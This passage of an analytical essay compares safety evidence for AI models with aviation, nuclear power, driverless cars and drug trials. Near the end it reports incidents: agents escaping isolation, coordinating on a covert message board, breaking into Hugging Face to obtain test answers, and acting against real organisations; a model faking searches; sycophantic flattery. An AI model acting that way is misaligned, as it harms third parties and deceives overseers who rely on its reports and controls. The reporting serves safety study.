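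*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses these estimates to predict how risk grows as more people use a model. It takes the test questions most likely to draw out the bad behaviour and extends their pattern to much larger sets of questions. The mathematics comes from extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records. Nobody can build a test set of billions of questions, but the paper argues that a forecast for billions only requires extending a line slightly further on a graph with logarithmic scales.

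The method depends on the line staying straight beyond the data and on future questions resembling those in the test, as the paper acknowledges. The paper suggests building test sets from earlier public use or small trial releases, and it leaves uncertainty estimates for the forecasts to future work. Without those estimates, the forecasts are hard to use for decisions about catastrophic harm, because a small error in the slope can produce a large error in the forecast for a billion questions.

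*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) checked a related forecast against questions it had held back. The forecast was the probability that at least one of n questions would carry a risk of harm above some threshold. If a share F of all questions falls at or below the threshold, the probability that all n do so is F^n, and the probability that at least one is above it is 1 − F^n. For example, if 99.99 per cent of questions are at or below the threshold, 10,000 questions have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one above it.

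The researchers had 7,725 questions, made by paraphrasing 309 originals 25 times each. They estimated the risks from 30 per cent of them and used the rest to stand in for public use. The forecasts were reliable at several thresholds, which is encouraging, but they extended only from about 2,300 questions to about 5,400 from the same collection. A day of 100 million conversations is about 43,000 times as large as the set they estimated from. If none of the 2,300 questions had exceeded the threshold, the rule of three would again have meant that up to 0.13 per cent of all questions could still exceed it. A forecaster can claim a lower figure only by assuming that the curve holds beyond the data.

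These methods seem most useful for accidental failures among ordinary users, where a developer has many past conversations to learn from. They help less with attackers, whose questions are unlike past ones, or with models that behave differently when tested.

### Certifying an AI system by statistics

Levy and Perl propose that regulators use such measurements to pass or fail a system for certification. They complain that the EU's AI Act and other major frameworks require developers to control risk without giving a number for how much risk is acceptable. Under their scheme, a public authority sets a maximum failure probability, δ, and describes the range of inputs over which the system must meet it. A tester then calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate within that range, and the authority certifies the system only if the bound is no higher than δ.

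The scheme uses existing statistical tools. The tester takes an input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies with added glare or noise. For each copy, the tester records the system's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a mathematical adjustment, the tester can use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would outscore the right one, even if that never happened during the test. The tester repeats this for many inputs, averages the results, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error.

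The tool's estimates came within 1 per cent of the true values on small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where an exact calculation was possible. When researchers added random typing errors to sentences given to language models, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution, which removes the mathematical guarantee. In one comparison with exact counts, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points. But Levy and Perl's worked example is an emergency braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours, and an error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

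The sample size is a bigger obstacle. Levy and Perl say that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples they need. For a failure probability of one in a billion and 99 per cent confidence, they would need more than two quintillion (2 × 10^18), because the inequality's margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. Simply counting failures would require about 4.6 billion tests without a failure, which is far fewer but still impractical for most purposes. The scheme looks workable for limits such as one failure in a thousand, but much less so for the limits that regulators would want for disasters.

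Levy and Perl cite aviation as proof that regulators can set and verify such strict limits for complex systems, but the history that Littlewood and Strigini give offers less support for this. The aviation industry's software standard in the early 1990s set no numerical limit on software errors, because its drafters had found no trustworthy way to estimate their probability. It relied on good engineering practice and documentation instead. British nuclear guidance did not allow designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems.

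The braking example is a proof of concept, and nobody has yet certified a real system this way. The certificate would also not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the stated range. Even so, the first step is valuable because it would require a regulator to state publicly what failure rate it accepts before seeing the results.

### Driverless cars, where people can count the failures

Driverless cars are among the few AI systems for which such a comparison already exists. Serious crashes are hard to miss, American companies must report them, and human drivers are an obvious benchmark. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe.

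American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than people, the same fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take more than 500 years, to have an 80 per cent chance of showing it. Showing the same improvement for injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before public release.

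Waymo, a robotaxi company, has since driven much of that distance with paying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death. The second figure means about three crashes instead of an expected 58, a gap too large for chance to plausibly explain.

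The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a conclusion similar to Waymo's, which deserves some caution because the company was assessing its own product. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

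The choice of benchmark affects these figures. Waymo weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they require judgement. The average human driver is also a modest standard, since the average includes drunk or exhausted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly answers this. The study found that Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than human drivers of recent-model cars.

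The comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven relatively little on freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have a similar concern, that the cars travel only on city roads Waymo has already mapped. A good record in Phoenix is therefore limited evidence of how safely the cars would drive during a Minneapolis winter.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful one. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that was the minimum for showing that a fleet with no deaths was no worse than average. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it took the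 place of the other driver. The simulations are useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but they can't reveal a new kind of mistake that only a driverless car would make.

The published totals also combine many versions of the software. Waymo's cars have had roughly one crash with serious injury or death per 90 million miles. If a new version doubled that rate, the fleet might drive tens of millions of miles before the change showed in the figures. Waymo therefore judges each new version before release by other means, including a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The crash comparison checks that judgement afterwards, using miles the cars have already driven among the public, and Waymo says it is not meant to settle what "safe enough" is.

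Nobody can make the same check on Waymo's competitors, because American rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Without the mileage, ten crashes could mean an excellent record or a terrible one. Likewise, nobody can judge an AI developer's record if it discloses harmful incidents but not how much people used the model.

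## When experience makes a technology safe: jetliners, Concorde and reactors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new American airliner is safe before it carries passengers. The FAA requires each safety-critical system to average more than a billion flight-hours between failures. Butler and Finelli's calculations showed that nobody can test a system for that long, yet airliners appear to meet the requirement. John Downer's *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) examines how this is possible and whether engineers could expect to do the same for nuclear reactors.

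### Certifying what nobody can test

Officially, engineers close the gap with redundancy, which means fitting backups that take over when a part fails. Suppose a part and its backup each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000 squared, or 1 in 100 million. Engineers can test for the 1 in 10,000 figure in a laboratory, and they calculate the 1 in 100 million figure from it.

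The calculation goes wrong if one event can disable both parts. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in June 1982. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. Nobody had considered volcanic ash, which clogged all the engines. They restarted after the aircraft sank below the ash cloud. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and the shrapnel cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems, although the manufacturer had designed each one to work if the others failed.

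Laboratory tests are also imperfect copies of real flights. The FAA has testers fire dead birds from a cannon into an engine to find out whether it can survive hitting them. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, and experts still argue about the species, the number and the speed. Even a slight difference between the test and a real flight could make a claim of one failure in a billion hours meaningless, though these details matter little to someone who only wants to know whether an engine usually survives a bird.

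So the FAA's predictions ought to be unreliable, but Downer finds that they have held up for most modern airliners. The predictions can be checked because airlines buy thousands of nearly identical aircraft and fly them almost continuously for years, which eventually provides enough data. Downer cites an estimate by Barnett and Wang that a traveller would have to take a random flight every day for 19,000 years to have a better than even chance of dying in a crash. That is a risk of about 1 in 10 million per flight.

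### Long records, stable designs and investigated failures

Downer's explanation is that the FAA relies on how earlier airliners have performed, not on tests and calculations as its paperwork implies. Its experts satisfy themselves that the changes since then will do no harm, and assume that the new airliner will be about as reliable as the old ones. An insurer estimates a driver's risk in much the same way.

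This works only if the new airliner closely resembles the old ones. Downer uses the term "design stability" for the industry's reluctance to change its designs. Composite materials and fly-by-wire controls, in which computers relay the pilot's commands, promised to save weight and therefore fuel, but manufacturers adopted them only after air forces had used them for decades. Downer says manufacturers have spent almost seventy years refining the same basic airframe.

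A long record and a stable design are enough to predict an airliner's reliability, but they don't improve it. If nobody had investigated the early crashes, the FAA could have accurately predicted that new airliners would crash as often as old ones. To improve reliability, engineers also have to find out why something failed, correct the design and carry the correction into later aircraft. Downer calls this recursive practice, a term he borrows from Edward Constant. Investigators sometimes spend years searching the ocean floor for wreckage. Boeing collects what it learns in a volume called *Design Objectives and Criteria*, which its engineers use when they plan a new airliner.

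The de Havilland Comet, an early British jetliner, is the classic case. After two Comets were lost in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that metal fatigue had caused cracks at the corners of the rectangular windows. Repeated loads had gradually cracked metal that could easily have borne any one of them. Pressure tests had not revealed the problem because they did not reproduce some of the relevant conditions. Airliners have had rounded windows since.

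Some lessons are much narrower. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) examines an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet in April 1988, killing a flight attendant. Boeing had divided the fuselage skin into ten-inch panels with reinforcing straps between them, so that a tear would open one small flap and release the pressure safely. But salt water had seeped between poorly bonded metal sheets, corroding them and straining the rivets, and the resulting cracks ran through many panels at once. Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", one that happens because a reasonable engineering belief turns out to be false. The official investigators put more of the blame on the airline's maintenance, so it is debatable how far anyone could have foreseen the failure.

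Engineers could apply what they learned about rivets and salt water to other 737s, but it would be of little use for an aircraft with a different kind of fuselage. If manufacturers redesigned their airliners every few years, they would keep losing this knowledge. They also need a great deal of flying to acquire it, because an unusual combination of salt, age and poor bonding may take millions of flight-hours to cause an accident.

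### Concorde's short record

Concorde's designers gave up most of this experience, so the record of ordinary airliners was a poor guide to its safety. It cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice as fast as any airliner now in service. That speed required a new wing shape and heat-resistant alloys. The aircraft also flew unusually high, which put new demands on the pressurised cabin.

Concorde entered service in 1976 and had no fatal crash for 24 years. In July 2000, a strip of titanium on a Paris runway set off a chain of failures that killed 113 people, as Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture* recounts. Concorde's record had looked excellent until then, but only 14 of the planes ever carried passengers, and they made only about 50,000 flights before the airlines retired them in 2003. By the rule of three, even if none of those flights had ended in a fatal crash, they would have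 ruled out only a fatal crash rate above about 1 in 17,000 flights.

One crash in 50,000 flights is too little data to estimate Concorde's crash rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 2 million. Even the lowest rate in that range is higher than the 1 in 10 million implied by the estimate for airliners in general, which supports Downer's view that Concorde was much less safe than ordinary jetliners.

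Downer points out that Concorde's design contributed to the crash, even if running over debris was bad luck that any aircraft might have. Its engines shared housings, an arrangement that regulations forbid on other jetliners. Regulators grounded the whole fleet for more than a year while engineers made extensive changes. Downer thinks they should never have approved such an unfamiliar design, and probably would not have without the British and French governments' political investment in it.

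### Reactors are too few and too varied

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assesses reactors by the same official method, combining tests of parts with calculations about redundancy, but it has far less operating experience to draw on. The world had about 400 commercial reactors before the Fukushima accident of 2011. If they had all run for sixty years without an accident, they would have accumulated about 210 million hours. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours without an accident.

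Reactors also differ from one another much more than airliners do. Designers have used several methods of cooling the core and have changed each type considerably over the decades. Even plants of the same type and generation vary, because builders adapt them to local risks such as earthquakes and floods. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts in other countries stressed that their reactors were different. They may have been right, but Downer notes that, by the same reasoning, one plant's years without an accident are no evidence about the safety of another.

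A record too short to confirm a very low accident rate can still be long enough to refute one. Downer cites estimates of about one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 years of reactor operation, far more often than official assessments had predicted. He concludes that governments should plan for meltdowns instead of treating them as too improbable to consider. They might, for example, reconsider evacuation plans written for small leaks and the practice of building several reactors side by side.

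### How much of the credit belongs to experience

Some scholars of engineering think that sociologists make too much of the limits of tests and models. Walter Vincenti argued that engineers seek what is useful more than what is true, and Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer agrees, and says his own argument applies only to extreme reliability. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he calls rigorous analysis and oversight "undoubtedly vital" but argues that they stop being enough long before a system is as reliable as a jetliner. To go from one failure in 10,000 hours to one in 100,000, engineers have to anticipate events ten times as rare, and each further tenfold improvement is harder because the events are ten times rarer again.

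That is a reasonable division of the credit, but Downer doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from experience. Computer modelling, pilot training and air traffic control also improved as airliners became safer. His cases still make it plausible that experience was necessary for the last and hardest gains.

Design stability is also hard to define. Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aviation engineers saw the move to composite materials as a radical innovation. Downer replies that this only shows how conservative the engineers are. His reply is a little too convenient, because a theory that counts every successful change as small can never be proved wrong. The decades of military use are better evidence for his view.

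The 737 MAX, the latest version of an airliner from the 1960s, shows that an old design does not guarantee safety. Two crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, and Downer attributes both disasters to avoidable design shortcomings. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another in flight, apparently because nobody had fitted the bolts properly. Regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a "light modification", but Downer doubts that they can ever define the difference exactly. That leaves much to the judgement of the manufacturer, which saves money by calling a change small.

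Nuclear operators may learn from one another more than the comparison with airliners suggests. After Three Mile Island, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to share lessons between plants. Regulators also rewrote their rules after the accident, and the new rules were useful at reactors of many designs. Downer accepts that some lessons carry over, such as not putting every backup generator underground, but thinks they cannot replace the detailed knowledge that airliner manufacturers have gathered. The operators may well have made their plants much safer, but Downer's stronger point is that they have too little experience to prove it statistically.

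### What one AI model's record says about the next

AI developers have plenty of experience to learn from. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Developers can hear about a fault within hours and send a correction to every user at once, whereas an airline has to take each aircraft out of service to repair it.

But their designs change often. Willison (2025) noted that GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, had received five major updates in about a year.

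OpenAI researchers have measured how far one model's safety record carries over to the next. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in four ChatGPT models used between August 2025 and March 2026. The rates of 11 kinds rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. An unexpected fault had also appeared with GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer.

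The older record was still useful. Overall, the researchers' forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than simply assuming it would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Past experience is therefore a fair guide to common faults in closely related models, but it helps least when behaviour changes substantially, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

Their method is meant to carry experience from one model to the next. They take real conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for misbehaviour. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. Models are also less likely to recognise these simulations as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2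 to tell tests from real use, it classed at least 98.9 per cent of conventional tests as tests but only about 5 per cent of real conversations, and its rate for the simulated conversations was much closer to 5 per cent.

The simulations can be badly wrong, however. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator 1.7 times in 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame this mostly on differences between the simulated and real systems, which they expect engineers can reduce. They also concede that the simulations would probably miss very rare failures.

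Old conversations are also limited to what people asked of the old model, and better engineering will not remove that limit. If a new model can run a company's computers for a week, nobody will have asked its predecessor to do that, just as no ordinary airliner had flown at Concorde's speed.

### Iterative deployment and the sycophancy rollback

OpenAI calls learning through release "iterative deployment". In 2019, it initially withheld its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, explains that the company at that earlier time expected artificial general intelligence to arrive as a sudden leap. By 2025 it expected a series of gradually more useful systems, and reasoned that the way to make the next system safe was to "learn from the current system". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes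 two further reasons from the post, that release gives society time to adapt and that it lets people enjoy the benefits.

The safety part of this argument depends on something like design stability, because people can learn about the next system from the current one only if the two are sufficiently alike. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had a different objection. He thought the post subtly tipped the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). People can accept the argument for learning from use and still disagree about who has to prove what before a system is used.

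A few weeks later, a ChatGPT update tested the idea. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, which the company recognised as a possible danger to mental health. Users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

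OpenAI's tests before release had missed the fault. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that testers had instructions to assess tone and style but none about sycophancy. Some still said the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI released it anyway, partly because it had done well in A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one.

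The case partly supports iterative deployment, because wide use exposed in three days a fault that the company's tests had not. But the fault was easy to find, since it affected many ordinary conversations and users could see it for themselves. Bad advice that harmed a few people months later would have been much harder to trace to the update. OpenAI might also have caught the problem earlier if it had taken its testers' doubts more seriously.

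The A/B tests suggest that failures can be harder to recognise in AI than in aviation. A crash is unmistakably a failure, but users may rate a flattering answer highly, so some of the feedback OpenAI received from real use favoured the faulty version. Sending an update to everyone quickly also spreads a fault as fast as a correction, whereas an airline that finds a defect in a new airliner may have only a few of them in service.

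OpenAI has since put more emphasis on limiting use while it learns. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model got round restrictions in ways that the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions instead of each action separately. Then it restored limited access. The company concluded that testing before release has to be combined with close monitoring and the ability to pause or withdraw a model.

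This resembles Downer's recursive practice and is more cautious than the 2025 version of the argument, but the evidence that the repair worked is thinner. OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though it gave no figures. The safeguards missed only some actions that OpenAI judged minor. OpenAI also saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after restoring access, but a few weeks of limited use can rule out only fairly frequent failures.

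By September OpenAI was also describing progress as less continuous. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. If each new level brings unfamiliar behaviour, experience with the current model is less useful for the next one, and the 2025 argument is weaker. Developers could regain some of that usefulness by changing less between versions, or by keeping an older model in the riskiest uses until its successor has its own track record. Airliner manufacturers similarly left composites to the air forces for decades.

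## Learning from near misses and staged trials instead of disasters

Airliners now crash so rarely that the industry can't learn enough from crashes alone. Airlines also study near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, according to Downer's LSE review of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls* (2014). Near misses are far more common than crashes, and investigators can learn from them without anyone dying.

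Near misses can be hard to notice. In 1989 a Boeing 747 trying to land in fog at Heathrow cleared a hotel by a few feet, and guests ran screaming into the street. But an air traffic controller who almost confuses two flights' call signs may come just as close to disaster without realising it. Even a controller who does realise may be the only person who knows, so investigators depend on people being willing to report their own mistakes.

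### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and dispatchers can submit reports.

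The FAA cannot use a report as evidence against the person who sent it. If it learns of the violation some other way, it can still record a finding, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and had no violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace therefore has a personal incentive to report it.

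At least two analysts with aviation experience read each report. They may phone the sender for details before returning the part of the form with the sender's name, stamped as proof of the date. If a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway marking, they alert the airport or the FAA. NASA puts many of the anonymous reports in a public database and describes some in a monthly newsletter. It has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a sender's identity.

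Nobody has measured how many crashes this prevented, because too much else improved at the same time. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA also required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. There is better evidence that people report more mistakes when they are protected. In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50, probably mostly because controllers reported more of these incidents, not because they made more mistakes.

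### Three Mile Island and inspections by other operators

The accident at Three Mile Island also followed a near miss that too few people heard about. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was at low power and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, urged the company to warn other operators against cutting back the water in those conditions. The company had not done so by 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators there made a similar mistake, and about half of the core melted.

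The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December in response to the accident, and every American operator belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching the staff work and comparing what they do with the best practice elsewhere. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. It keeps the grade from the public, but chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums.

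The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other*, because nuclear companies believed that another accident at the worst plant could close all the others. But embarrassment was not always enough to make a company improve. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the directors of the company that ran the plant, and the company's top executives left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once a regulator had shown that it would close a plant.

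The average American reactor had 2.38 "significant events" in 1985 and 0.10 in 1997. INPO and the NRC's new rules probably both contributed to the drop, but the figures don't show how much each did. INPO and the NRC also missed damage at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve, during years of inspections. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of steel to hold in the pressure.

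### Starting small

Drug developers also limit the harm done while learning by testing a drug on a few people before many. A phase 1 trial typically gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers to look for side effects and find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests it on up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 often on between several hundred and 3,000. The trade association BIO analysed trials from 2011 to 2020 and found that about 8 per cent of the drugs entering phase 1 eventually won approval in the United States. This shows how often a small trial spares a larger group a useless drug, but it is not a count of disasters avoided, because many of the drugs that were not approved were ineffective rather than dangerous.

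A staged trial protects people only if the results of one stage arrive before the next begins. In March 2006 doctors in London gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy men at intervals of about ten minutes. The dose was one five-hundredth of what had been safe in monkeys. All six men had received the drug by the time the first fell ill, about an hour after his dose. All six suffered organ failure but survived. European regulators later advised researchers to give a new drug to one person first and wait before giving it to others.

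Phase 3 trials still involve far fewer people than public use. By the rule of three, a side effect that appears in none of 3,000 patients could still affect one in 1,000, so regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval.

Biologists used a similar approach in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend the most worrying experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with precautions, including more secure laboratories for potentially more dangerous experiments. Many experiments also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. They agreed not to do the most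 dangerous experiments.

In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into detailed rules for the research it funded, and it began relaxing them within three years. By then researchers had evidence that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria survived poorly in the human gut. In one experiment, run in a high-security laboratory, mice that ate bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus did not become infected. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed only ordinary precautions or were exempt.

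Nobody knows of an epidemic caused by this research. The rules may have worked, but later evidence suggests the main reason is that the danger was never great. If so, the rules delayed some useful research for a few years and prevented little harm. The biologists could not have known this in 1975, but their rules allowed them to find out. Critics objected that scientists with a stake in the research had largely written its rules, and that the meeting set aside the question of deliberate misuse.

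### Organisations that cannot afford a major error

In the 1980s a group of researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied air traffic control, electricity grids and US Navy aircraft carriers, whose operators could not learn about their worst failures by trial and error. The researchers called them high-reliability organisations because they had few serious accidents despite dangerous work.

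Such organisations learned from minor faults and rewarded people who reported them. In one well-known case, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until someone found the tool, and they commended the sailor the next day. Researchers also found that these organisations distrusted simple explanations and, in an emergency, let whoever knew most about a problem decide what to do, whatever their rank.

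Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had studied Three Mile Island, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that even with good habits, some serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled if one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow thought that adding safety devices to such a system may make matters worse, because each device makes it more complex.

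The same evidence can often support opposite conclusions. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected alarming near misses with American nuclear weapons, and a reader can conclude from them either that the country was lucky or that its safeguards held every time.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that both sides classified their examples carelessly. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons in his most dangerous group, although airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident. He put mining and manufacturing in safer groups despite their many accidents. Perrow had admitted that he might have inferred some of a system's properties from its accident record, which would make the argument circular. These problems damage his ranking of industries more than his main claim, because inevitable accidents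 can still be rare, and sixty years without an accidental nuclear detonation is too short a time to refute him.

The criticism of the other side is more useful to someone designing a new system. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. They keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into separate sectors, so a controller usually has time to correct a mistake. The aircraft carriers also had slack, because the researchers observed them in peacetime, when officers could delay or divert a flight. The studies therefore show that attentive people can run a dangerous operation well if its design gives them time, but they give little reason to think people could do the same in a system that leaves no time.

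### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early summer 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, and OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards to see what they were capable of. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and to stop those on separate tasks from communicating. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions. They turned an internal software service into a message board, shared ways of reaching the internet, and searched other companies' systems for the answers to their test.

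One of those companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Between 10 and 13 July the agents broke into its servers and obtained passwords and some private data. About 1,200 agents had found the message board and 700 took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

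OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who later handled the problem did not know how significant this was. On 4 July the agents overloaded the internal service and it failed. The security team closed the routes it knew about, rebuilt the service (which happened to erase the message board) and let the tests resume. Within days the agents had found new routes. As with Davis-Besse in 1977, some people saw the warning but did not get it to those who needed it, though here they all worked for one company.

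The investigation found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents seldom gave up on an impossible task, and the longer they worked, the more they tried things that were out of bounds. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched them on for these tests. It says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well on the next one.

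OpenAI paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it reported in late August. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least this capable use tools in tests or in this kind of training. It is also training models to stop and ask when a task is broken. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within thirty minutes that the alert is false.

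Outsiders could check only part of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, and described what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Their inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning in May. INPO's inspectors would have started by asking how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Mission Local reports that the three investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine either question.

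### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a simulated hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

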